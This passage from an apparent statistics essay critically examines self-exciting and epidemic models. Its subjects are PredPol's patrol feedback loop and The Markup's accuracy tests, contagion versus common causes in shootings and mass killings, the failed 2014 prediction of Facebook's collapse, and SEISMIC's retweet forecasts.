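Ensign and colleagues emphasise that including reported crimes weakens the feedback loop without removing it. The table supports this, but also shows that the reduction is large. When reports and discoveries have equal weight, the error is about one percentage point for the similar districts and six or seven for the dissimilar ones. When discoveries have a weight of 10 per cent, the error almost disappears. In their simulations of PredPol's own algorithm, however, the forecasts still seemed prone to runaway feedback when residents reported many of the incidents.

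### Correcting for patrols

The proposed correction deliberately discards some discovered crimes. After the officer finds a crime, the algorithm draws a second ball and records the crime only if that ball has the other colour. If A receives 90 per cent of patrols, a crime found in A has a 10 per cent chance of being recorded, and one found in B has a 90 per cent chance. In the example, A then adds an average of 0.9 × 0.10 × 0.1 = 0.009 records a day, and B adds 0.1 × 0.11 × 0.9 = 0.0099. The ratio is 10 to 11, which matches the ratio of the crime rates and would hold for any other split of patrols. Survey statisticians similarly give less weight to people from groups they have oversampled.

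Police could filter PredPol's input in this way without changing the software. Ensign and colleagues simulated a year of forecasts 300 times with the Oakland data. The ordinary forecasts varied widely from run to run and did not converge on the correct split. The corrected forecasts stayed near it but were very noisy. Some noise is unavoidable because the correction discards many of the discovered crimes, about 82 per cent when patrols are split 90 to 10.

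In practice, the method would also need a record of where officers went. The Markup asked 38 police departments for such records, and only Plainfield, New Jersey, supplied enough for an analysis, according to *How we assessed the accuracy of predictive policing software* (2023). Every district would also need some chance of a patrol, because weighting can't account for unrecorded crimes in a district that officers never enter. The correction assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go. If they search people more readily in one district, the corrected records will still exaggerate crime there, as Ensign and colleagues acknowledge.

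### Does the loop affect burglary?

In Los Angeles, the earthquake-inspired model forecast burglaries and vehicle crimes, most of which victims report. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor, told the National Academies workshop that the model used incident reports and calls for service, but not arrests. It therefore belongs near the bottom of the table above, where the feedback loop is weak.

Lum answers that victims' reports are also biased, because some communities call the police more readily than others. But this is a different problem, since the error does not grow unless patrols change how willing people are to call. If people in one neighbourhood report only a third of burglaries, forecasts will underestimate burglary there year after year.

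In field trials in the Southwest division, Mohler and colleagues found that the model's boxes contained 4.7 per cent of crimes (46) on days when officers did not see the boxes and 3.9 per cent (38) on days when they did. If patrols had inflated the records, the share should have been higher on the days officers saw the boxes. The drop could easily be chance, but it fits deterrence better than runaway discovery.

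*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) examined arrests during the same trials. Two of the three researchers co-founded PredPol. The proportions of Black, Latino and white arrestees did not differ significantly between model days and analyst days (p = 0.70). Inside the boxes, officers made about twice as many arrests on model days, for example 208 against 102 in Southwest. The model's boxes there also had about twice as much crime, so arrests per crime were nearly the same.

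The comparison of ethnic groups is not very conclusive, because only about 3 per cent of arrests on analyst days and 6 per cent on model days happened inside the boxes. Arrests elsewhere would have masked most changes within them. A separate test on the boxes alone also found no significant difference, but it covered fewer than 500 arrests. Brantingham and colleagues had no data on stops and searches, and they acknowledge that their study cannot show whether arrests were biased under both methods. They also did not test directly for a feedback loop, which would have meant checking whether recorded crime grew over time in the places the model kept choosing. They warned that forecasts based on arrests, or on offences that police pursue at their own discretion, might have worse effects.

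In 2021 The Markup analysed the company's actual forecasts and found that they disproportionately sent officers to neighbourhoods with more low-income, Black and Latino residents than the surrounding city or county. But in the 11 departments that shared arrest data, the arrest rate in flagged areas was the same whether or not the software had predicted a crime there that day. This is some evidence against a strong feedback loop through arrests, though it might only mean that officers ignored many of the forecasts.

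### The Plainfield forecasts

Two years later, The Markup tested the forecasts' accuracy in Plainfield and published the result under the headline *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes*. It examined 23,631 forecasts from February to December 2018. Each predicted one category of crime in a box about 500 feet (150 metres) wide during a police shift of just over 11 hours. Fewer than 100, or under 0.5 per cent, matched a reported crime. The rate was 0.6 per cent for robbery and aggravated assault, which the software combined, and 0.1 per cent for burglary.

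Plainfield suited such a test because its police hardly used the software. Officers visited only 129 of the 23,760 boxes on the full list, and officials said that even those visits were coincidences. The Markup excluded the 129 visited boxes from its analysis. Patrols could have done little to raise or lower the number of recorded crimes.

The 0.5 per cent figure is the share of boxes that had a matching crime, whereas the trials in Los Angeles and Kent measured the share of crimes that fell in a box. The two can differ greatly when there are many boxes and few crimes. Plainfield had 336 crimes of the relevant types in 297 days, a little over one a day, while the software issued 80 forecasts a day. Even if every crime had fallen in exactly one matching box, the hit rate would have been only 1.4 per cent.

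The trial results look just as bad on this measure. The model's 46 successes in Southwest came from 4,680 boxes (40 a day for 117 days), a hit rate of about 1 per cent, even though the area had more than eight target crimes a day and any of the three crime types counted as a success. The Plainfield software did well on the trials' measure, the share of crimes captured. It captured 34 of 336 crimes, or 10 per cent, compared with 4.7 per cent in Southwest and 9.8 per cent in Maidstone.

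The Markup reports the 10 per cent figure but considers it less useful, because the software is meant to get officers to a place before a crime happens. That is a reasonable view for a police chief deciding how to use patrol time, since more than 99 out of 100 visits would be to a box with no matching crime. But neither percentage is much use for testing the model unless it is compared with the result of a rival method that uses the same number of boxes.

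The Markup's analysis of Plainfield did not compare the forecasts with an analyst's choices, a map of the past year's crimes or even a set of random boxes. It describes the forecasts as only slightly better than throwing darts at a map, but The Markup did not calculate how many crimes random placement would capture. At any given time, the boxes for robbery and assault covered at most about 2 per cent of Plainfield's roughly 15.6 square kilometres, even at the slightly larger size that The Markup used to allow for imprecise addresses. They captured 20 of 139 such crimes, or 14 per cent, which is about seven times what random placement would achieve. The burglary boxes covered up to 3.4 per cent of the city and captured 8 of 116 burglaries, or 7 per cent, but with so few burglaries that is only weak evidence of any skill.

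Random selection is a weak baseline, however, because street robbery concentrates in a few places that local officers know well. A map of past robberies might also have captured 14 per cent. In the field trials, the model beat maps of crimes from the past three and seven days, but neither Mohler and colleagues nor The Markup compared it with a map covering a longer period.

### What happened to PredPol

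PredPol became the most widely used predictive policing software in the United States, according to the R Street Institute, but some of its early customers stopped using it. The inspector general of the Los Angeles police concluded that there was not enough data to show that the software reduced crime, and the department dropped it in 2020. That same year Santa Cruz, the California city where PredPol began, became the first in the country to ban predictive policing. Plainfield paid $20,500 for its first year and later stopped using the software too. In Elgin, Illinois, the police chief wrote that officers thought their own experience led them to similar predictions. The Markup reports that when the department complained, the company warned that the software might not work especially well in places with little crime.

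The company renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and began to sell more general tools for managing patrols. In 2022 it offered the police in San Ramon, California, three levels of service, and only the most expensive included automated daily guidance on where to patrol. San Ramon chose the cheapest. Geolitica shut down at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, the maker of the gunshot-detection system ShotSpotter, hired Geolitica's engineers and took over its customers, but told The Markup that it had not bought any of the crime-prediction code.

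Place-based forecasting survives in the United States in 2026, mostly as a feature of larger products. SoundThinking sells ResourceRouter, which its 2026 product list describes as an "Interactive Patrol Solution". The R Street Institute reports that the company has made prediction part of a wider suite. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell which patrols followed a forecast, which makes it harder to study how forecasts affect crime data. In 2024 some members of Congress urged the Department of Justice to stop funding predictive policing until police departments could show that they would not use it in discriminatory ways.

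In the UK, Kent Police stopped using PredPol in 2018. In August 2025, the government announced plans for a map of England and Wales that would use AI to show where crimes such as knife attacks are likely, with a target date of 2030. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that forecast criminal behaviour by profiling individuals. PredPol forecast where crime would happen and used no personal information, so similar software would generally fall outside the ban.

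## Shootings as contagion: triggering or common cause

One shooting can lead to another when the victim's friends retaliate, and news of a mass killing might prompt someone else to attempt one. Researchers have therefore fitted the aftershock model to gun violence as well as burglary, and several have concluded that violence is contagious. But shootings also cluster because some places, periods and groups of people are more dangerous than others. Both explanations can produce much the same list of dates and locations, even if the police record every shooting accurately.

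### Two districts with constant rates

Suppose a city has two districts, one with 10 shootings a month and the other with 1, both at constant rates, and no shooting affects any other. The average is 5.5 a month per district. A shooting picked at random has a 10 in 11 chance of being in the more violent district, so the average rate in the district where it happened is (10 × 10 + 1 × 1) / 11, or about 9.2 a month. The rate around a shooting is therefore about two thirds higher than the overall average, even without any triggering.

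A Hawkes model with a single background rate for both districts fits this difference as an effect of triggering. If triggering fades slowly, the model's rate in each district is roughly the background rate μ plus the branching ratio n times the district's past rate. To match the data, μ + 10n must equal 10 and μ + n must equal 1. The only solution is n = 1 and μ = 0, which would mean that earlier shootings triggered all the later ones. A model with a separate background rate for each district fits equally well without any triggering.

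As with burglary, timing helps somewhat to distinguish triggering from a common cause, because a permanent difference between districts does not fade as aftershocks do. An estimated triggering effect that lasts many months is therefore suspect. One that lasts days is better evidence of triggering, but a feud or a holiday weekend can also raise the rate for a few days.

Reinhart and Greenhouse (2017), in *Self-exciting point processes with spatial covariates*, used simulations to measure the error caused by leaving out a risk factor. They generated crimes on a grid, using two local risk factors and a known amount of triggering, then fitted the model with and without the second factor. Leaving it out raised the estimated branching ratio by 0.18 on average and made the aftershocks seem to last 70 per cent longer. If the true ratio were 0.3, an error of 0.18 would raise the estimated mean cluster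 size from 1.4 events to 1.9. The two risk factors were unrelated to each other, so in an ordinary regression leaving one out would not have biased the other estimates.

The same thing seems to happen with real crimes. Reinhart and Greenhouse fitted a model to 2,892 burglaries in Pittsburgh and got a branching ratio of 0.76 when population density was the only local condition included. The ratio fell to 0.59 when they added other conditions, such as the share of owner-occupied homes, and to 0.45 when they also allowed thefts to trigger burglaries. Even that may be too high, because the fitted models still predicted too few crimes early in the record and too many later, which is typical when local conditions are missing. A model that relies too heavily on triggering predicts too few crimes at the start because there are few past events to trigger new ones.

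### Similar friends

Other studies follow violence through social networks instead of across a map. They face a similar problem, because people tend to form ties with others like themselves, which sociologists call homophily. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) illustrates the problem with a parent's question: if your friend jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? If Ian jumps after his friend Joey, Joey may have inspired him, they may have become friends because they both enjoy thrills, or the bridge may be collapsing under both of them.

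Shalizi and Thomas prove that observational data generally cannot separate contagion from homophily when the similarity involves a trait nobody has measured. The argument has three steps:

1. Joey's past behaviour gives information about his hidden trait, in this case a taste for danger.
2. Since people with similar traits become friends, Joey's trait gives information about Ian's.
3. Ian's trait affects what Ian does next.

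Joey's behaviour therefore predicts Ian's later behaviour whether or not Joey influences him. Adjusting for age, neighbourhood or Ian's own past solves this problem only if the adjustments capture everything about the hidden trait that affects friendship or behaviour. Assuming all relationships are linear doesn't solve it either.

One proposed test for influence used one-sided friendships. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey does not name Ian, Joey should influence Ian more than Ian influences Joey, whereas a shared trait should produce the same correlation in both directions. Shalizi and Thomas simulated 5,000 networks of 400 people in which nobody influenced anybody. In about 77 per cent of the networks, the difference between the two directions wrongly suggested influence, because the people named as friends differed systematically from those who named them.

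*Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) describes another source of error, environmental confounding, in which friends share the same surroundings. Two friends who spend their evenings on the same dangerous corner both face a higher risk of being shot, even if they have nothing else in common.

### Mass killings

Mass killings are in some ways an easier case. The killers rarely know each other, so friendship cannot explain the clustering, and news coverage is an obvious way for one killing to influence another. The main difficulty is that mass killings are rare.

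*Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings* (Towers, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues, 2015) fitted a Hawkes model to 232 US incidents from 2006 to 2013 in which someone killed at least four people. The model's background rate followed a running average of the data, so that slow changes over the years would not count as triggering. On average, each mass killing triggered 0.28 more (95 per cent range 0.10 to 0.56), and the effect faded over about 13 days. This implies that a mass killing initially raises the average rate of 0.08 a day by about 0.02, or roughly a quarter. For 188 school shootings, the estimate was 0.22 more per shooting.

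Towers and colleagues found no significant contagion in shootings with three or fewer deaths, and suggested that these might attract too little attention to be contagious. But the estimate for those shootings was also 0.28, with a range from 0 to 0.62, so they could be as contagious as the larger shootings or not contagious at all. The Trace (2023), a news outlet that covers gun violence, points out that the study did not test whether news coverage was responsible.

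In *Mass killings in the United States from 2006 to 2013*, Adam Lankford and Sara Tomek reached the opposite conclusion from the same 232 killings. They generated 500 random sets of dates and compared the clusters in those sets with the clusters in the real dates. They found no evidence of short-term contagion, although they said copycat effects might exist over longer periods.

Towers, Mubayi and Castillo-Chavez (2018), in *Detecting the contagion effect in mass killings*, replied that this test could not have found the effect. Lankford and Tomek had measured the share of killings that came within 14 days of the previous one. Random timing predicts 69 per cent, the contagion model predicts 71 per cent, and the actual figure was 71 per cent. With 232 killings, chance alone typically moves the percentage by about three points. The contagion model mainly predicts extra killings in the first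 few days and fewer after about a week, and these partly offset each other in a 14-day count.

The reply also included a test on new data, which is rare in this field. Towers and colleagues applied both models, as fitted to 2006–2013, to 102 killings from 2014 to October 2017. The contagion model again described the gaps between killings better. This is reasonable evidence that mass killings cluster over a few days. It is weaker evidence of contagion, because the only alternative tested was a model with random timing, and any other cause of clustering would also have made the contagion model fit better.

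Other studies' estimates depend heavily on how they treat the background rate. Boyd and Molyneux (2021), in *Assessing the contagiousness of mass shootings with nonparametric Hawkes processes*, fitted a more flexible model to four lists of mass shootings, but kept the background rate constant over time.

| List of shootings | Period | Events | Further shootings per event | Of these, within 14 days |
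|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brady Campaign | 2005–2013 | 477 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Stanford | 1999–2016 | 262 | 0.72 | 0.43 |
| Gun Violence Archive | 2012–2020 | 2,669 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Mother Jones | 1999–2020 | 92 | 0.46 | 0.01 |

Towers and colleagues had used most of the Brady list for their estimate of 0.28 for smaller shootings. Boyd and Molyneux attribute their much higher figure to contagion that lasts longer than the earlier model allowed. But their model assumes a constant background rate, which causes the same problem over time as using a single rate for two districts causes across space. If shootings become more common for any reason, the model can account for the increase only as triggering. Such changes can be large. In the Mother Jones list, 40 per cent of the shootings came in the last five years of a 21-year period. Boyd and Molyneux suggest letting the background rate vary in future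 models.

Diouane and Silver (2026), in *Modeling Perpetrators' Fate-to-Fate Contagion in Public Mass Shootings In The United States*, examined whether a gunman's survival or death affects what later gunmen do. They used 200 shootings from 1966 to 2024, including 72 in which the gunman survived. They estimated that each of those 72 triggered an average of 0.34 later shootings in which the gunman died at the scene (range 0.09 to 0.81). However, their model held background rates constant over 58 years, while public mass shootings rose from about 2.3 a year before 2000 to 5 a year afterwards. When they fitted the two periods separately, the estimate fell to 0.10 for the first and 0.25 for the second. A drop would be expected if the model for the whole period had counted part of the long-term rise as triggering, but with so few shootings it could also be chance.

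Other researchers have found little or no short-term contagion. Douglas King and Sheldon Jacobson found that the rate of mass killings was steady for more than a decade and that some types seemed to occur at random, according to the University of Illinois' *Mass killings happen randomly, yet rate has remained steady, study finds*. Diouane and Silver report that James Alan Fox and colleagues found no effect of news coverage on the number of shootings soon afterwards. They also report that *Temporal analysis of the clustering and hypothesized social contagion of mass killing* (Hornberger, King and Jacobson, 2025) detected no prominent contagion but found some evidence of a subtle effect.

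Imitation clearly happens in individual cases, since some attackers have named an earlier killer as their model. In a study by Lankford and Jason Silva, which Diouane and Silver summarise, nearly 80 per cent of copycats attacked more than a year after their role model, and the average gap was about eight years. A model with a 13-day effect cannot detect imitation on that timescale. *When severe violence becomes a script*, a 2026 paper on media exposure and violence, argues that the conflicting studies do not directly contradict each other, because some test whether the overall rate rises after a killing and others examine whether one particular killer influenced another. That argument holds for the copycat cases, but it does not explain the dispute between Towers and Lankford, who disagreed about the same short-term effect in the same data.

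### Gunshot victims in Chicago

The best-known study of contagion in everyday gun violence is Green, Horel and Papachristos's *Modeling Contagion Through Social Networks to Explain and Predict Gunshot Violence*, which followed a network of people in Chicago from 2006 to 2014. The network linked people whom the police had arrested together. It contained 138,000 people, including almost 10,000 gunshot victims, according to Chicago magazine's *How Violence Cascades Through Chicago*. The paper compares shootings to a disease that spreads through blood rather than air, because the risk depends on whom people associate with and not only on where they live.

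Green and colleagues used a Hawkes process in which each shooting raised the risk for the victim's associates. For each victim, the model could identify an "infector", the earlier victim most responsible for the exposure. It attributed 63 per cent of the shootings to contagion. On average, victims were shot 125 days after their infectors.

One shooting could plausibly lead to another, since a victim's friends may retaliate and become targets themselves, or start carrying guns. But Shalizi and Thomas's proof applies directly to this kind of network. People who commit crimes together tend to have similar habits, enemies and neighbourhoods, and arrest records capture only some of these similarities. If a rival gang shoots two members of the same group four months apart, the first shooting may have led to the second, or an earlier feud may have led to both. The average delay of 125 days fits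 a long-lasting shared danger at least as well as quick retaliation.

The model could still help find people at high risk, because someone whose associates have recently been shot may be in danger under either explanation. Green told Communications of the ACM that the study modelled victims, not shooters, which he thought gave public health a larger role. Chicago Policy Review's *Using Social Networks to Predict Gun Violence in Chicago* (2017) also describes the aim as identifying likely victims early enough to protect them. However, any claim about how many other shootings this protection would prevent depends on contagion.

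### Gunfire in Washington and across the country

Charles Loeffler and Seth Flaxman studied more than 9,000 gunshots that acoustic sensors recorded in Washington, DC, from 2010 to 2012. Like seismometers, the sensors register events whether or not anyone reports them, but only in areas where they are installed. Loeffler and Flaxman concluded that gunfire spread in space and time, but only slightly, and that most of the clustering came from places where gunfire was persistently common.

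In *Scaling Hawkes Processes*, Ko, Zhang and Holbrook (2026) fitted a Hawkes model to 412,376 acts of gun violence across the whole country from 2014 to 2024 and got a very different figure. In their model, each act triggered an average of 1.15 more, typically within a couple of kilometres and after an average of 75.8 weeks. They call the process "explosive" because a branching ratio above 1 means growth without limit.

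Much of this result comes from the model's background rate, which can change from week to week but is the same everywhere in the country. The model can therefore account for the difference between a large city and an empty desert only by treating later shootings in the city as triggered by earlier ones. The two-district example had the same problem, and its estimates were similar. Here, the background accounts for only about 2 per cent of the shootings. The ratio of 1.15 triggered shootings per shooting exceeds 1 partly because it includes shootings that the model predicts after the data end. Within a ten-year record, the ratio is about 0.98, very close to the value of 1 in the two-district example, which had no triggering.

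The fitted values also imply that gun violence should grow by about 11 per cent a year. *Enhancing Gun Violence Surveillance with Endemic-Epidemic Modeling* reports that the US firearm homicide rate fell from a peak of 6.36 per 100,000 people in 2021 to 4.3 in 2025. Homicides are only part of the gun violence in the larger dataset, but a fall of about a third is hard to reconcile with an explosive process.

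Ko and colleagues write that they "cannot fully trust our inference" because they did not compare the model with any competitor. They also find the narrow range around the main estimate, 1.15 to 1.16, "particularly distressing". The range reflects only the uncertainty that would remain if the model were correct. With 412,376 events, that uncertainty is very small, and more data would narrow the range further even if the model were wrong.

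One proposal is to judge such models only by their forecasts. A model could be fitted to all the data up to a given month and used to forecast the next four weeks, and this could be repeated about 120 times over the ten years. This would be much better than checking the fit to past data, but it would not by itself show whether shootings trigger one another or share a common cause. A model that attributes the high number of shootings in some places to triggering can forecast well because those places continue to have many shootings. It would be useful to compare its forecasts with those of a model that gives each place its own background rate.

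### What interruption can achieve

In the bridge example, holding Joey back makes Ian less likely to jump only if Joey influences him. If each would jump anyway, because both like danger or because the bridge is collapsing, holding Joey back doesn't change what Ian does.

If shootings trigger other shootings, preventing one also prevents those it would have led to. The average total prevented is 1 / (1 − n), where n, the branching ratio, is the average number of shootings that each one directly triggers. If the Chicago estimate of 63 per cent reflects only contagion, preventing one shooting prevents about 2.7 in total. If the true ratio is 0.13, the figure estimated for burglary in Los Angeles, the total is 1.15. If all the clustering comes from common causes, the total is exactly 1, and a city might do more good by spending its prevention money on those causes.

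Violence-interruption programmes are based on the idea that one shooting leads to another. Outreach workers, some of them former gang members, mediate disputes and try to talk people out of retaliating. The best-known programme, Cure Violence, began in Chicago under the epidemiologist Gary Slutkin. Evaluations have been mixed. In Baltimore, Daniel Webster and colleagues (2012) found fewer shootings or killings in some of the neighbourhoods with a programme. In Pittsburgh, Jeremy Wilson and Steven Chermak (2011) found that a similar programme did not reduce homicides, and that gun assaults rose in the areas it served relative to comparison areas. Neither city chose the neighbourhoods at random, so other differences between areas with and without a programme could have affected the results.

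An outreach program could reduce shootings even if violence is not contagious, because outreach workers also settle disputes that have not yet led to a shooting and help people find jobs, which would lower the background rate. If violence is contagious, a program could still fail because its workers reached too few of the people who were about to retaliate.

### Designs that can separate the two

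The most direct test is an experiment that also follows people who receive no help themselves. Researchers could offer a programme to randomly chosen people at high risk, then count gunshot injuries among the associates of those who were and were not offered it. Random selection makes the two groups of associates similar on average, in both measured and unmeasured traits. If the associates of people offered the programme have fewer injuries, preventing violence against one person has probably protected another, provided the outreach workers did not help the associates directly. The trial would have to be large, because shootings are rare even among people at high risk.

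When an experiment is impossible, a comparison group that shares the hidden traits but not the influence can help. Shalizi and Thomas describe a study by Felix Elwert and Nicholas Christakis that compared each pair of people with a third person who was similar to them but could not affect the outcome. For shootings, the third person could be a future associate, someone the police arrest with the victim later but who had not met him at the time of the shooting. If future associates face the same extra risk after a shooting as current ones, the cause is similarity. If current associates face a higher risk, the difference is an estimate of contagion, although some of it may arise because current associates spend more time in the same places as the victim.

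Shalizi and Thomas also suggest repeatedly splitting a network into two random halves and testing whether past events in one half predict later events in the other. Because this test does not select pairs of friends, homophily alone should not produce a positive result. They warn that the test may have very little statistical power, and it fails if one person's hidden traits affect another person directly.

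Large disasters abroad provide something close to an experiment on whether news coverage triggers mass killings, because they push shootings off the evening news and have no other obvious connection to them. Michael Jetter and Jay Walker used such disasters in a 2018 working paper, which Boyd and Molyneux cite, and found that more television coverage led to more mass shootings over the following days. Fox and colleagues, in contrast, found that coverage had no short-term effect, but Jetter and Walker's design is better suited to the question, because a disaster abroad is unlikely to share a cause with an American shooting.

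## Epidemic models of online popularity: Facebook's predicted collapse and the spread of posts

Online popularity looks like a better subject for an epidemic model than shootings, where it is often unclear whether one led to another. People can only share a post they have seen, and many join a social network because their friends already use it. Researchers have used epidemic models to forecast whether a website will keep its users over several years, and how many more people will share a post over the next few days. The best-known forecast about a website was badly wrong, but forecasts about posts have had some success.

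### A model in which leaving is contagious

Cannarella and Spechler (2014), in *Epidemiological modeling of online social network dynamics*, treated joining a social network as an infection and leaving it as a recovery. Cannarella and Spechler, both graduate students at Princeton, doubted that the SIR model's constant recovery rate suits a website, because users do not join for a fixed period but lose interest when their friends do. They therefore made leaving contagious too:

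dS/dt = −βSI

dI/dt = βSI − νIR

dR/dt = νIR

Here S is the share of people who might join, I the share who use the site, and R the share who have left or refuse to join. The only change from the SIR model is that νIR replaces γI. In the version fitted to Facebook, ν is about 0.05 per week, so one user in 2,000 leaves each week when R is 1 per cent, and one in 40 when R is 50 per cent.

Nobody can leave a network in the model unless R starts above zero. Even a tiny starting value can only grow, because the equations don't let anyone return from R to I, so every such network eventually empties. Cannarella and Spechler acknowledge that the model predicts eventual decline for all networks.

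They argued that leaving spreads between people, citing a study in which mobile phone customers were more likely to switch networks if their contacts had. But friends also resemble each other and see the same offers from rival companies, so the study is only weak evidence of contagion.

### From MySpace to Facebook

Social networks rarely publish detailed activity data, so Cannarella and Spechler used the number of Google searches for a site's name. They began with MySpace, which News Corp bought for $580 million in 2005 and sold for $35 million in 2011. Searches for it rose and fell over the same years. The new model's squared error was about three quarters lower than the ordinary SIR model's, which they took as validation.

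In October 2012, searches for "Facebook" jumped by about 20 per cent in under a week and stayed at the higher level. Cannarella and Spechler attributed the jump to a change in Google's search algorithm and corrected for it before their analysis by multiplying all later figures by 0.804. Searches for "Twitter" also jumped, but by less, which supports their view, though they knew of no public explanation of how the algorithm change could have caused such a jump.

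With the correction, the fitted curve peaks in mid-2012, falls to about 79 per cent of the peak by January 2014, when the data end, and reaches 20 per cent a year later. Without it, the January 2014 level would be about 98 per cent of the mid-2012 level. Searches would still have fallen during 2013, but from a higher level.

To show the uncertainty, Cannarella and Spechler also looked for the earliest and latest collapse among curves whose squared error was at most 15 per cent larger than the best-fitting curve's.

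| Curve | Leaving rate ν (per week) | People in group R at the start, per billion | Facebook at 20% of its peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest collapse | 0.082 | 1 | July 2014 |
| Best fit | 0.050 | 2,350 | January 2015 |
| Latest collapse | 0.027 | 410,000 | February 2016 |

The three curves fit the search data almost equally well, but their initial numbers of people opposed to Facebook differ by a factor of about 400,000. In this model the whole decline starts from that initial group, and ten years of data barely constrained its size. Cannarella and Spechler noted that the decline depended entirely on the searches after 2012, and that without them the data also allowed a curve on which Facebook stayed the same size forever. They gave later dates in their conclusion than in their table, predicting that Facebook would lose 80 per cent of its peak users between 2015 and 2017. Newspapers around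 the world repeated those dates.

### What happened to Facebook

Facebook reported 1.23 billion monthly users for December 2013, so an 80 per cent loss would have left it with about 250 million. Instead, its reported monthly users grew by about half over the three years of the predicted collapse, from 1.39 billion in December 2014 to 2.13 billion in December 2017. Daily users, a stricter measure, rose from 757 million in December 2013 to 1.40 billion in December 2017.

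Roughly 80 per cent of the world's internet users had a Facebook account at the end of 2014, almost exactly when the best-fitting curve reached 20 per cent, according to *Is this the end for Facebook?* (DeLegge and Wangler, 2017). *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) reports that the company, now called Meta, averaged 3.64 billion daily users in the third quarter of 2026. That figure combines Facebook, Messenger, Instagram and WhatsApp, so it does not show how many people still use Facebook itself.

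### The parody

Six days after the paper appeared, Mike Devlin, Lada Adamic and Sean Taylor of Facebook published a reply, which Language Log's *The pending demise of Facebook (and Princeton)* quotes at length. They applied the same kind of reasoning to Princeton, using trends in Google searches to predict that the university would lose half its students by 2018 and have none by 2021. They also used a decline in searches for "air" to predict that the planet would run out of air by 2060.

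The flaw behind the joke is real. Google reports searches for a word as a share of all searches, so the figure can fall because people search more for other things. Searches can also fall while use rises. Many people were moving from computers to phones in those years, and someone who has installed the Facebook app does not need to search Google for "Facebook" to reach the site.

Search data had reflected use earlier, though. Searches for Facebook overtook searches for MySpace around April 2008, the month in which Facebook reportedly passed MySpace in worldwide traffic. Searches were probably a reasonable measure of use while people reached both sites in the same way, but they might not always do so.

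The parody did not address the comparison with MySpace. One reader of Language Log complained that Facebook could have refuted the paper with its own usage data instead of mocking it.

### One precedent and an assumed decline

Will Oremus made a more serious criticism in Slate. Language Log's rough summary of it is that anyone who assumes Facebook is like MySpace will find that it is. Cannarella and Spechler chose MySpace because it had already risen and fallen. A single site chosen for that reason cannot show how often or how quickly large networks collapse.

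The researchers also fitted the model to MySpace's entire history, including its decline. A real test would have fitted it only to searches up to the peak, then compared the predicted decline with the actual one. The model also left out competitors. MySpace's users had an obvious alternative in Facebook, which was growing as MySpace shrank, but in 2014 Facebook had no rival of similar size.

The model used to predict Facebook's collapse assumes that every network dies, and better data would not have removed that assumption. *Analysis of Infectious-Recovery Epidemic Models for Membership Dynamics of Online Social Networks* (Cooney, Prieto-Castrillo and Bar-Yam, 2016) extends the model so that it grows at the same exponential rate at first but can leave any proportion of people on the site in the long run. Data from the growth years cannot distinguish the two models, just as early case counts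 cannot distinguish a disease that gives immunity from one that does not. People who quit Facebook can rejoin, and new people reach the age to join every year. The prediction of extinction depends on neither happening, so the model's failure is a category error as well as a poor fit.

Unlike a germ, Facebook tried to keep its users. It employed thousands of people to do so, and it bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. *Sick of Facebook?* (Freiberger, 2014) explains that the model implies no strategy could "vaccinate" users against leaving. The model's rates β and ν stay constant whatever the company does.

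### Retweets as aftershocks

Adamic, one of the parody's three authors, also worked on a more tractable problem. In 2014 she and other researchers published a method for predicting whether a cascade, meaning a post and all the shares that follow from it, would keep growing. A year later, Zhao, Erdogdu and colleagues (2015), in *SEISMIC*, adapted the Hawkes process to predict how many retweets a tweet would eventually receive. The rate of new retweets at time t is

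λ(t) = p(t) Σ nᵢ φ(t − tᵢ)

The sum covers the original tweet and every retweet so far. Each one reaches nᵢ followers, and φ describes how long people take to respond. The infectiousness p(t), which can change over time, is the chance that someone who receives the tweet will retweet it. The equation has no background rate because every retweet descends from the original tweet.

Follower counts correspond to magnitude in ETAS, so a retweet by a celebrity is treated like a large earthquake. The response curve, φ, also resembles the one for aftershocks. Zhao and colleagues found that φ is roughly flat for the first five minutes and then falls as a power of time with an exponent of 1.24, well within the usual range for earthquakes.

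Suppose a woman with 18,000 followers posts a tweet, and after an hour 100 people with 20 followers each have retweeted it. In total, 20,000 people have received it. According to the response curve, about half of the people who will ever respond do so within an hour, so the model treats 10,000 of them as having had their chance. The forecast then takes four steps:

1. The estimated infectiousness is 100 / 10,000, or 1 per cent.
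2. The other 10,000 should produce another 100 retweets directly.
3. Each of these reaches 20 more people and so triggers 0.2 further retweets on average. With a branching ratio of 0.2, the 100 become 100 / (1 − 0.2) = 125, for a final total of 225.
4. Tweets go stale, so the forecast multiplies the 125 by a correction factor, which is 0.562 after one hour. That leaves 70 more retweets and a total of 170.

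The full method gives recent retweets more weight in step 1. If the infectiousness were 5 per cent, the branching ratio would be 1 and the formula would give an infinite total, so SEISMIC makes no forecast in such cases. After an hour, 1.3 per cent of tweets had no forecast for this reason.

One example was a tweet that joked about the death of Muammar Gaddafi and mentioned Justin Bieber. Chevrolet's account retweeted it after about half an hour, which seems to have been inappropriate. The tweet's estimated infectiousness stayed above the threshold for the first 70 minutes, and it became one of the most retweeted in the dataset.

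### How accurate were the forecasts?

Zhao and colleagues had every tweet from a month in 2011, more than 3.2 billion including retweets. They set the model's parameters using one week of tweets, tested it on tweets from the following eight days, and counted each tweet's retweets for two weeks.

| Time since the tweet | Median error | Error exceeded by 1 tweet in 4 | Error exceeded by 1 tweet in 20 |
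|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 25% | 44% | 71% |
| 1 hour | 15% | 30% | 62% |

SEISMIC's median error was about 30 per cent lower than that of the competing methods, which included a regression that multiplies the current count by a fixed number. An hour after posting, its list of 500 likely hits included 82 of the 100 most retweeted tweets. Later aftershock-type models improved on it, and *Marked Self-Exciting Point Process Modelling of Information Diffusion on Twitter* (2018) reports more accurate predictions than SEISMIC's on tweet data.

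The 15 per cent figure understates the error in the model's predictions, because it is a share of a total that includes retweets that had already happened. In the worked example, a 15 per cent error would be about 26 retweets, more than a third of the 70 that the model had to predict.

The test was also limited to tweets with at least 50 retweets, so SEISMIC's results apply only to posts that have already succeeded. Such tweets are rare. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) found that fewer than 3 per cent of tweets in a later dataset of tweets with links were retweeted by ten or more people.

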